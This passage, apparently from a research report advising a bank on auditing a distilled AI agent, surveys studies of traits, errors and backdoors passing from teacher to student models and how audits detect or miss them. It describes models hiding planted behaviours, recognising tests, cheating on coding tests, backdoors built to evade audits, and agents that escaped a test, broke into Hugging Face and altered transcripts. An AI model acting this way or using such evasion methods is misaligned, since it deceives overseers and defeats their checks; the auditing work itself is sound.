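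Syed recommends this check for fine-tuned models from third parties, partly because it needs only one pass through the model per prompt. The evidence is still thin for the bank's purposes. Syed counted stray code, which is very different from a choice between deleting and archiving. The program that counted it made no errors on 60 human-labelled answers, but by the rule of three its error rate could still be as high as about 5%. A control model fine-tuned on secure code produced a direction with no measurable effect. This is surprising, since almost any fine-tuning shifts activations somewhat, and other researchers should repeat the experiment.

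The examiner also needs the right base model. Syed translated a direction from one model family to another and subtracted it. Stray code declined in 6 of 12 pairings, but random directions often worked about as well, so the intervention was apparently just disrupting the model. The bank should therefore confirm the declared base with a signature or a comparison of weights before it interprets any difference from that base.

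A change inside a model does not reliably predict how the model will act. Masud and Shefa found that both 4-bit versions of their panda model kept more than 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, yet one version expressed the preference about four times as strongly as the other. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests in public fine-tuned models and their base models. In some models this direction had hardly changed, but scores on safety and ability tests had dropped.

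### Tools that put activations into words

Other methods are meant to describe a model's internal state in terms a person can read. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in their base models. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had planted, including some acquired through subliminal learning.

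Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions, but it does not directly reward them for being true. When AI agents investigated models with planted misalignment, agents with this tool did better than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data. The researchers also used it in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, where it revealed signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

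Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says Anthropic needs them because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar change of priorities, from fully reverse-engineering models to practical safety problems. It also wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models acting in complex environments, as a banking agent would.

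The bank could reasonably use an internal comparison to decide where to test more. If the tools found words about disposal or cleaning when the student read ordinary account records, the bank should write more deletion tasks. If they found nothing, it should still run the tasks it had planned.

### What examiners get to see

All these checks depend on access, and outside examiners of the most advanced models usually have little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants more access, it normally negotiates a private contract and can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the examiner publishes.

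Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. They also want every audit to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, because a conclusion may become misleading within days of a change to the model.

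Outside investigators may have only limited access to a model, even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed.

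The bank is in a stronger position with its student, because it holds the weights and can run any test it likes. The teacher is harder to test. If it is a commercial model, the bank can probably buy access and run its own deletion tasks, provided the developer still offers the version the supplier used. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the bank must rely on earlier test results, preferably signed by whoever ran them. A teacher the supplier trained privately is the hardest case, and the bank should make access to it a condition of the contract.

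### Repairing a student that fails

A failed student may still be worth saving, particularly if the alternative costs far more. Most of the available repairs aim to restore lost refusals. One of the simplest, task arithmetic, uses two related models, the base and a version of it with extra safety training. It adds part of the difference between them to the student:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

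The calculation takes seconds, but the right $\alpha$ is hard to know in advance. Seth and colleagues tried it on a medical assistant whose refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests had fallen from 87.0% to 57.5% during fine-tuning. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the refusal rate rose to 72.0% and medical knowledge was almost unchanged. In a separate run at full strength, the repair lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score from about 50% to 20.7%. On the credit-risk model, combining two kinds of repair raised the refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests to 97.5%, above its original level. However, 83.3% of answers to the fair-lending prompts still contained biased justifications.

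Seth and colleagues damaged the models themselves, so they knew what had gone wrong. They leave open whether their guidance applies to a third party's model with an unknown history. Han and Takahashi worked with models published by others, which is closer to the bank's situation. They extracted a direction associated with safe answers from each base model and packaged it as an adapter for any model descended from that base.

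They scored 12 such models on safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The eight Llama descendants averaged 4.2 points below their base, and the adapter recovered 2.3 of those points. With the adapter, their safety scores were higher than the base model's. The four Qwen descendants had instead begun to refuse many harmless requests. The adapter recovered only 36% of their overall loss, and gains in safety more often came with losses in helpfulness or ability.

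A good score after a repair can also be misleading. In tests by Seth and colleagues, training one model to forget harmful material raised its refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%. They warn that the rate alone does not distinguish a careful model from one that refuses indiscriminately. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

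None of these repairs was designed for the bank's problem. Its student needs to keep handling dormant accounts, but archive more of them and delete fewer. The supplier could retrain the student on records from a teacher that prefers reversible actions, but it might then avoid deletion even when deletion is required. Students that Dang and colleagues trained on such a teacher's records took a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that required deletion, compared with 1.0% for the base model. The bank might be legally required to erase some of its dormant accounts.

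Any repair to the weights also produces a new file, which the supplier's signature and test results do not cover. The bank or the supplier would have to record the repair, sign the new file and rerun all the tests.

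## Does the teacher's character still matter after cleaning?

A supplier that has to retrain a failed student must choose a teacher again. If traits could survive filtering only between models with the same base, the supplier could pick a teacher unrelated to its student and filter the records, and the bank could stop asking what the teacher was like. But if traits pass more widely, no pairing is safe by default, and every record should identify the teacher.

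### Number lists and unrelated models

The best evidence for relying on unrelated teachers comes from experiments with number lists. Blank and colleagues prompted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to love cats, then trained students on number lists it generated. Students built on the same model named cats in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0%. In Qwen students of four other sizes, the rate changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. Lists exchanged between Qwen and OLMo passed on no preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that training two models on similar data may not give them the matching internal structure that such transfer needs.

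In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) nevertheless found transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. They used small open models that exist in many versions, so they could change one thing at a time. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
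|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even in the last row, chance would rarely have produced a third as many successes. A few students of unrelated teachers gained far more than the median, up to 61.1 points, but the largest of these gains often followed long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Swapping the teacher and student could change the outcome greatly, so a test in one direction doesn't reliably predict the result in the other.

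The two sets of results may be compatible. If Blank and colleagues are right, number lists mostly carry the effects of a steering vector that are specific to one model, while ordinary text can also carry effects that any model would share. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes one route that needs a shared base model and another, through the output vocabulary, that worked without one. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), text from the student's own model family shifted the student's biases far more than text from another family did. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that existing preference data selected to carry sycophancy or misalignment passed the trait to several different student models. Using an unrelated teacher therefore probably removes much of the risk from number lists, but less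 of the risk from the kind of text that suppliers use.

### Correct answers from two teachers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested ordinary distillation between different base models. They made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 unfinished sentences about decisions. For a sentence about a change with a 2% chance of injury, the harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat 2% as low enough. During training, they also pushed each version's activations towards the opposite ending, so that it had to learn its preference firmly.

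The teachers were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, faster routes would halve delivery times but bring a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safe option in 56.3% of such scenarios and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%, compared with 50.6% for the original model. The teachers' scores on knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following hardly changed.

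All versions of the teacher then answered questions in science and other technical subjects. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version answered correctly, and trained students on one correct answer to each. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Tang and Yen repeated the procedure with teachers built from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table shows how much more often the harm-avoiding teacher's student chose the safe option than the harm-accepting teacher's student did.

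| Student | Gap with Qwen3 teachers | Gap with Mistral teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 13.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Ministral-8B | 15.2 points | 6.0 points |

The two Qwen2.5-7B students ended up nearly as far apart as their Qwen3 teachers, which differed by 31.4 points. The Granite results are better evidence of transfer between families, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company and share most of their vocabulary. The weaker results with Mistral teachers are hard to explain. Those teachers were 26.8 points apart, yet their Granite students hardly differed, and Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

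The two largest gaps are also somewhat inflated. When Tang and Yen trained the Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students of the Qwen3 teachers twice more with new random seeds, the gap fell to 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and to 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. In every run, the gap was still far too large to be explained by chance in the test scenarios.

These results show that comparing a student only with its own base model can hide the teacher's influence. Granite chose the safe option in 24.1% of scenarios before distillation and in 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, which looks like a slight improvement. But when Granite learned from the unmodified Qwen3-32B instead, the rate rose to 44.7%. The harm-accepting teacher's influence was therefore a smaller improvement, which the bank could detect only by comparison with a student of another teacher.

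Refusal tests would not have revealed the difference either. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students' ranking did not consistently follow their teachers' character. This is unsurprising, since the teachers hardly differed on these tests. Granite complied with 7.0% of HarmBench requests after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, down from 10.5% before distillation, so a recipient relying on this test would have seen no reason to reject the model.

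The difference also appeared in tool use, though less reliably. In one test, the proper tool kept failing while a forbidden tool with an openly harmful name remained available. Among scenarios in which Granite used any tool, it chose the forbidden one in 74.7% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 68.1% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. This comparison is sensitive to how the test scores unfinished scenarios.

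### Attempts to remove the difference

Part of the difference came from divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would continue the same text differently. They made up about 2% of the answers, and the most common were mostly function words, punctuation and formatting. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, 35% of the uses of "how" were divergence tokens, compared with none in the other teacher's. When Tang and Yen excluded these positions from the training target, the gap shrank from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions instead left gaps of 27.1 and 26.1 points, respectively.

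The Granite result is convincing, but the Qwen2.5-7B result is less so, because changing only the random seed had already produced a gap of 18.7 points. Masking divergence tokens mostly stopped the transfer in the number-list experiments, so answers in ordinary prose seem to carry a tendency in other ways too.

Tang and Yen next had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the teachers' answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still chose the safe option more often. The gap ranged from 3.7 points when Ministral rewrote answers for a Ministral student to 26.5 when Granite rewrote them for Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of rewriter also affected the student's behavior. After training on the unmodified teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B was 14.5 points less harm-avoidant than before distillation if Ministral had rewritten them, and 18.6 points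 more harm-avoidant if Granite had. A supplier that cleans its data by having another model paraphrase it has in effect added a second teacher, so the record should name both.

Safety training after distillation gave mixed results. Tang and Yen tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, with 5,000 general safety pairs. Granite's rate of safe choices rose from 28.1% to 65.5% when it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher, and from 44.7% to 72.5% when it had learned from the unmodified one. The difference between the two students shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. A recipient may reasonably care more about the final rate of safe choices than about the remaining difference, and by that standard the training worked well for Granite. A drawback was that Granite also became less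 willing to accept minor damage to property for the sake of its task.

Fine-tuning the students on safety responses backfired. All four students fine-tuned this way then chose the safe option in less than 8% of scenarios and complied with far more harmful requests. Diluting the data by replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's worked better, raising the rate of safe choices from 31.0% to 47.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.1% to 38.2% for Granite.

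### When the teacher only scores answers

In on-policy distillation, a supplier may have no teacher-written text to mask, rewrite or dilute. Tang and Yen therefore had Qwen2.5-7B and Granite write their own answers to the same questions, while a Qwen3 teacher only scored them. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B chose the safe option in 35.8% of scenarios after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores and 28.4% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's. For Granite, the rates were 42.5% and 33.4%. These gaps are much smaller than those from training on teacher-written answers, but they show that scores alone can transfer a tendency between different base models.

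Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a stronger effect when teacher and student shared a base model. They made teachers misaligned by training them on one kind of bad response, such as harmful medical advice, and used these teachers to train students on harmless prompts. Students acquired more misalignment when the teacher scored their answers than when they trained on the teacher's text. The prompts affected how much misalignment the students acquired, but the teacher determined where it appeared. It spread most to prompts that asked for the same kind of work as the teacher's bad responses, such as advice, even on another subject. If the bank knows that a teacher gives bad medical advice, it should test the student's advice about money before the student's summaries of medical articles.

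A shared base model does not always make the effect stronger. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested on-policy distillation on 30 pairs of different models, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of them. In 13 pairs, the teacher built on a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built on the student's own base model. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, they removed animal names from the scores. Almost none of the preference then passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed between copies of the same model. A supplier could apply this remedy to a preference for an animal, but it would be harder to apply to a readiness to delete things, because there is no short list of names to remove.

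### More data make a trait clearer

Suppliers usually generate more data to get a more capable student. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, studied how this affects hidden traits. They told each teacher to prefer one of 16 animals, collected lists of numbers from it, and trained students on datasets of different sizes. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose more than its preference for any other candidate for only 2 of the 16 animals. With 40,000 examples, this happened for 14. Students trained on small datasets often favoured a related animal instead, so a teacher that preferred tigers might produce a student that favoured lions.

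When Dong and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 training rows, the traits became clearer as more of the rows were unique. They did not establish why, but a simple statistical account fits the result. Suppose each example pushes the student 0.01 units towards the trait and about 1 unit in some random direction. After 1,000 different examples, the pushes towards the trait add up to 10 and the random ones to about 32 (the square root of 1,000). After 40,000, the totals are 400 and 200, so the trait stands out. Repeating the same examples increases both totals in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the trait stand out more.

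More serious traits grew in the same way. Dong and colleagues gave one teacher a system prompt that made it evil and trained students only on the numbers it generated. Language models judged 10.7% of answers unsafe for a student trained on 10,000 examples, 23.0% for 20,000 and 33.7% for 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. Human judges gave similar figures. The students' rate of opening replies to harmful requests with a refusal hardly changed, which is another reason not to rely on refusal tests.

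When the teacher and student came from different model families, the effects on animal and plant preferences were weaker and noisier, but they still grew with the data. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT. After training on 100,000 examples, none of which contained the name, a student built on Google's Gemma ranked GPT first among possible identities. So a supplier can't rely on tests of a small pilot student if it then trains the product on a hundred times as much data. The bank should ask how many distinct records were used to train the tested student and the one on sale.

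### How errors pass

A student can also inherit its teacher's ordinary mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students tended to share their teachers' errors more than their correct answers, and that this imbalance grew as training relied more heavily on the teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports a more favourable result from particle physics, where networks classify the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student did when trained without a teacher, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

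In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in teacher models and tracked whether students picked it up. The teachers ended a list one item early in about 20% of outputs, much as an agent might report on only seven of eight dormant accounts. The students, smaller models from the same families, almost never made this mistake at first. The study compared two versions of on-policy distillation. The forward version trains the student towards the token the teacher would choose at each point, while the reverse version scores the student's own tokens, as Thinking Machines describe. Within 42 training steps, the forward version raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points, and the reverse version raised it by less than 0.05 points.

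The reason lies in how often the student tries the error. If the teacher makes it with probability $q$ and the student with probability $p$, the average push towards the error is proportional to

$$q-p \quad\text{(forward)}, \qquad p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) \quad\text{(reverse)}.$$

With $q$ at 0.2 and $p$ at 0.0007, the forward push is about 0.2 and the reverse push is about 0.004, or roughly 50 times weaker. The reverse push is weaker because the student has to make a mistake before the teacher can reward it. Li and colleagues found that this formula predicts which method passes on the error, but not how fast the error is passed on.

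The reverse version delays such an error but does not reliably block it. In training runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired it. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake in 0.11% of outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. This may be why scores alone were enough in Tang and Yen's experiment, where the students already accepted harm in most scenarios. The result also matters for the bank, because the untouched Llama model in Dang and colleagues' agent experiment chose a destructive action first in 1.2% of trials. The starting rate needed for this effect varied between models, and nobody has measured it for deletion, but a behavior that the base model already shows occasionally is probably easy to reinforce.

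Li and colleagues also show how a test can miss an inherited error. Many evaluations have the model pick its most likely token every time. A mistake that a student makes one time in five is seldom its most likely choice, and the Qwen3 students appeared free of it under this setting. The bank should test the agent with the same sampling settings it will have in use, and run each task several times.

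### What would settle the question

Tang and Yen built their teachers to differ, and few commercial teachers are likely to differ as much on the trait a recipient cares about. Their training sentences also resembled the test, since many set an operational goal against harm to people. One of their six teacher–student pairs showed practically no effect. Every student had 7 or 8 billion parameters and learned through an adapter, the method Nief and colleagues blame for subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo obtained transfer while training all of a model's weights, but that model had only 160 million parameters.

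Results from the unmodified teachers hint that ordinary differences between teachers matter too. Qwen2.5-7B chose the safe option in 35.3% of scenarios before distillation, in 45.6% after learning from the original Qwen3-32B, and in 26.6% after learning from the original Mistral model. Nobody designed that 19-point difference between the two students. But it is not clean evidence of inheritance, because the Mistral teacher chose the safe option in 36.8% of scenarios, and its student ended up well below both that figure and its own starting point. The style of the answers and the choice of questions may also have affected the results.

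A decisive experiment would use perhaps ten widely used teachers that nobody had altered. Researchers would measure each teacher's readiness to accept harm or delete things, then collect its answers to a shared set of prompts, keeping only correct answers that pass the filter and matching them for length and format across teachers. They would train students from several unrelated base models on these answers, including large students with all their weights trained, and test whether a teacher's tendency predicts its students' tendency. If students of the same teacher vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, near the upper end of what Tang and Yen observed, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two teachers would take about ten students per teacher.

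The evidence so far favours keeping the teacher in the record, since harm avoidance followed the teacher in five of Tang and Yen's six pairs and naming a teacher takes an honest supplier very little effort. If teachers' tendencies predict students' behaviour even when the base models differ, every record needs the teacher's name and its results on the relevant tests. If they don't, the bank could treat an unrelated teacher and a good filter as adequate protection against inherited traits.

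## Can an auditor find a trait that nobody named?

The bank could also stop asking about the teacher if an audit of the finished student would reveal whatever the student had inherited. But most of the tests described so far looked for traits that somebody already had in mind. Dang and colleagues, for example, tested for deletion because they had planted that habit themselves. An auditor who had never thought of deletion might have tested for rudeness or political bias and approved the student. If audits miss traits that nobody has thought of, the bank needs the student's history to know what to look for.

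*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Tamas Madl, June 2026) covers three cases in which a trait passes from teacher to student by different routes, and the route determines which audits can work.

### A check before training

Madl began with the digit-reading network described earlier, whose student trains only on images of noise. Before training the student, Madl calculated the first step $s$ that its weights would take. The check compares the direction of this step with $d$, the change that training had made to the teacher's weights. The resulting measure, called coverage, is the cosine of the angle between them:

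$$\text{coverage} = \frac{s^\top d}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Coverage is 1 if the student would move in exactly the teacher's direction, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. The theorem about shared starting weights guarantees only that the overlap $s^\top d$ is not negative, while coverage also measures how much of the student's step goes the teacher's way. In the earlier example with two weights, the teacher's training changed them by (0.1, 0) and the student's step was (0.05, 0.05), so coverage is about 0.71. For the student with the other base model, whose step was (−0.05, 0.05), coverage is about −0.71. Real networks have far more directions to move in, so their coverage is much closer to zero.

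Across 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between coverage and the student's final accuracy was about 0.95, where 1 would mean that coverage ranked all 54 correctly. The length of the first step predicted accuracy poorly. Images with a strong uniform tone produced long steps, but most of that movement was away from the teacher. Madl also forecast the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. Madl had expected one of these, fine-grained noise, to teach the student very little, but coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%.

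Nobody has to name the trait to calculate coverage, because $d$ contains everything that training changed in the teacher. The calculation requires the teacher's weights from before and after training, so a supplier could do it for its own teacher or an open one, but not for a closed commercial model. A useful teacher's $d$ would also include the skills the supplier wants to pass on, so high coverage would not be a bad sign in itself.

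### A preference for one word

Coverage was much less useful in language models. Madl fine-tuned small teacher models to favour a single token, such as "seven" or "owl", then trained students to match the teachers' probabilities for every other token. On neutral prompts, the students' probability of producing the favoured token still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in a Pythia model and 0.6 in a Qwen model.

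The preference passes through the output vocabulary, by the token entanglement described earlier. A model's last layer holds a list of numbers for each token. The model scores a token by multiplying each number in that token's list by the matching final activation and adding up the products. Related tokens have similar lists. If the list is (1, 0) for "eight" and (0.8, 0.6) for "seven", adding (1, 0) to the activations raises the score of "eight" by 1 and the score of "seven" by 0.8. A teacher that favours "seven" also favours "eight" and "nine" a little, and a student that learns these small preferences acquires the main one too. When Madl also left the 100 most similar tokens out of the training target, the probability of the favoured token fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency had no effect.

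Models trained separately on similar text develop similar relations between tokens, so this route doesn't require shared starting weights. In one test, Madl replaced the student's base model with a separately trained sibling. Coverage dropped from 0.29 to 0.07, but the preference passed to the student just as strongly. An auditor who treated a different base model and low coverage as signs of safety would have been wrong in all eight comparisons of this kind. Among the preferences tested in a Qwen model, coverage predicted which would pass no better than chance.

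Scanning the finished student worked almost perfectly. Madl trained 30 clean students to measure how much each token's probability varies by chance, then looked for the token that stood out most in each suspect student. The scan's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a bad student above a clean one) was above 0.99 in both model families. The favoured token was among the five most suspicious in all 32 students tested in each family. The trait is hard to see in the training data because the favoured token is missing from the target, but in the finished student the favoured token is the one whose probability has risen most.

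An auditor still has to interpret what the scan finds. When Madl compared OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a public model, with its base model, the words that had risen most included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid". These words reflect the cautious style that models normally learn when developers train them to follow instructions.

### A habit of flattery

Madl also trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. A student model then learned to match this teacher's probabilities for all words except those of agreement and correction, such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong". The training prompts still contained claims, so a habit could pass to the student more easily than through lists of numbers. The student's agreement with false claims rose by about 63% as much as the teacher's had. The student seldom produced words of agreement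 when a prompt contained no claim, so it had learned more than a general tendency to say "yes".

Single words carried little of this habit. Leaving out related words as well, which had nearly eliminated the preference for "seven", lowered the figure only from 0.63 to 0.59. When Madl combined the student's inner layers with the original model's output layer, the resulting model kept the whole habit. The reverse combination had almost none of it.

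None of the four kinds of audit that Madl tried reliably detected the habit. Coverage was slightly positive, at about 0.06, but it did not show which training data would pass on more of the habit. The scan showed that something about the student was unusual, but the words it picked out did not describe the habit, and removing their extra probability left the habit unchanged. Madl also compared students trained at high and low numerical precision, because low precision had removed most of the preference for single words. Precision made little difference to the flattery.

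Madl calls these results a lower bound on what audits can find, because a better audit might find more. A simple audit can already test for flattery, but the difficulty is thinking to look for it. The auditor presents the student with false claims and sees whether it agrees. Madl needed only about 20 facts to measure flattery this way.

A clean result from the wrong test can mislead the bank. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of favouring some word, a 20% chance of having a conditional habit such as flattery, and a 60% chance of having neither. The bank runs a test that finds 99% of word preferences but no conditional habits, and the student passes. The chance of a word preference drops to about 0.2%, while the chance of a conditional habit rises to about 25%, because the test has nearly ruled out one of the alternatives. If the bank records this result as "no hidden traits found", it will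 worry less about conditional habits, even though they are now more likely.

### Auditors without a list of suspects

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an auditor finds a trait without being told what it is. The test used 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Every version was also trained not to admit its behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write the beginnings of many different texts for the audited model to continue.

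Most of that improvement came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Models trained on demonstrations, as a distilled student is, were harder to audit. When Sheshadri and colleagues combined demonstrations with the stronger of their two methods for teaching concealment, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

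The agent sometimes had good evidence and still guessed wrong. Given impossible programming problems, one model wrote code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that inspects activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger auditor would probably do better today. The agent also had information that the bank's auditor would lack, namely that every model had a planted behaviour. Because all 56 models had one, the experiment cannot show how often such an agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

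An auditor can also use the student's predictions to decide what to test. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a fine-tuned model and its base on ordinary web text and, for every possible next token, subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's. It then counts which tokens appear most often among the largest increases. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. In models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. The method requires the right base model, and both models must split text into the same tokens.

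Such clues need checking, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents an old feature and make it look new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats features that seem to exist in only one of two models as hypotheses.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is harder to find than flattery, because ordinary questions don't bring it out and the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Whether a student can inherit a backdoor from its teacher depends on the form of distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoors with another hidden property, knowledge of a test's questions. Some teachers were trained on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students from the same model families then learned from number lists or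 answers to everyday questions, using either the written text or the teacher's probabilities. The table shows averages over four students and, for the backdoor, four triggers.

| What the student learned from | Score on GPQA | Refusals when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 26.3% | 2.2% |
| Written number lists | 29.4% | 2.1% |
| Written everyday answers | 31.1% | 1.3% |
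| Probabilities on number lists | 28.2% | 9.9% |
| Probabilities on everyday answers | 31.1% | 31.0% |

The knowledge passed in all four forms, although the gains are small and most of the results come from single training runs. A teacher that has seen a test's questions can therefore inflate its student's score, even if the supplier kept those questions out of the student's data. The backdoor did not pass through written text. Students that trained on written text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly fewer than the untouched models did. The backdoor often passed through probabilities, and one student refused 85.5% of triggered requests without having seen an example of the backdoor.

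Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each property affects the teacher's output. Knowledge of a test seems to shift a teacher's predictions broadly, whereas a backdoor leaves little evidence in written answers to ordinary questions, though the full probabilities can still contain faint traces of it.

Their first way of counting refusals would have hidden all this, because it counted a refusal only if the student repeated word for word the sentence the teacher had learned. By that count every student scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests in its own words.

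Dang and colleagues obtained a similar null result with agents. They trained three teachers to choose destructive actions when a certain phrase was present. The teachers did so in 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% of trials with the phrase, and in 6.0% to 11.6% of trials without it. The phrase changed the rate by at most one percentage point in students trained on the teachers' written records. Only half of these teachers' training examples were destructive, so they had learned the habit less firmly than the always-deleting teachers, and Dang and colleagues warn that this may explain the result.

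If the student is recorded as having learned only from written answers, the bank can be slightly more confident that the student inherited no backdoor, but an attacker can design some backdoors to survive distillation. A dishonest supplier could also train a backdoor directly into the student.

If the bank has the base model, it can look in the weights for signs of a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several methods on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best one subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the main directions of change in each layer and translates them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one of the first ten words named the backdoor's behaviour.

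Petrowitsch and colleagues describe this score as a way to compare methods, because calculating it requires knowing the right word. An auditor would see only the lists of words and would have to decide which, if any, looked suspicious. That judgment could easily be wrong. In a related search for triggers, the trigger ranked just as high in a clean control model, which had seen it with normal answers, as in the backdoored model. Attackers can also prepare for the audit. Backdoors that left no trace on ordinary text escaped methods that compare outputs or activations, and other changes hid backdoors from methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, and theoretical work suggests that some backdoors are undetectable in principle.

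### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural audits assume that a model acts during the test as it would in use. Recent models make this assumption more doubtful. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) cites evidence that models mention being tested increasingly often as their reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and advises readers to consider the results alongside its findings on how far the model recognises tests.

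Even partial recognition weakens a clean result. As calculated earlier, 300 clean trials put a student's rate of unjustified deletion below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the student recognised 80% of the tasks as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 60 trials would be evidence of its normal behaviour, and the limit would rise to about 5%.

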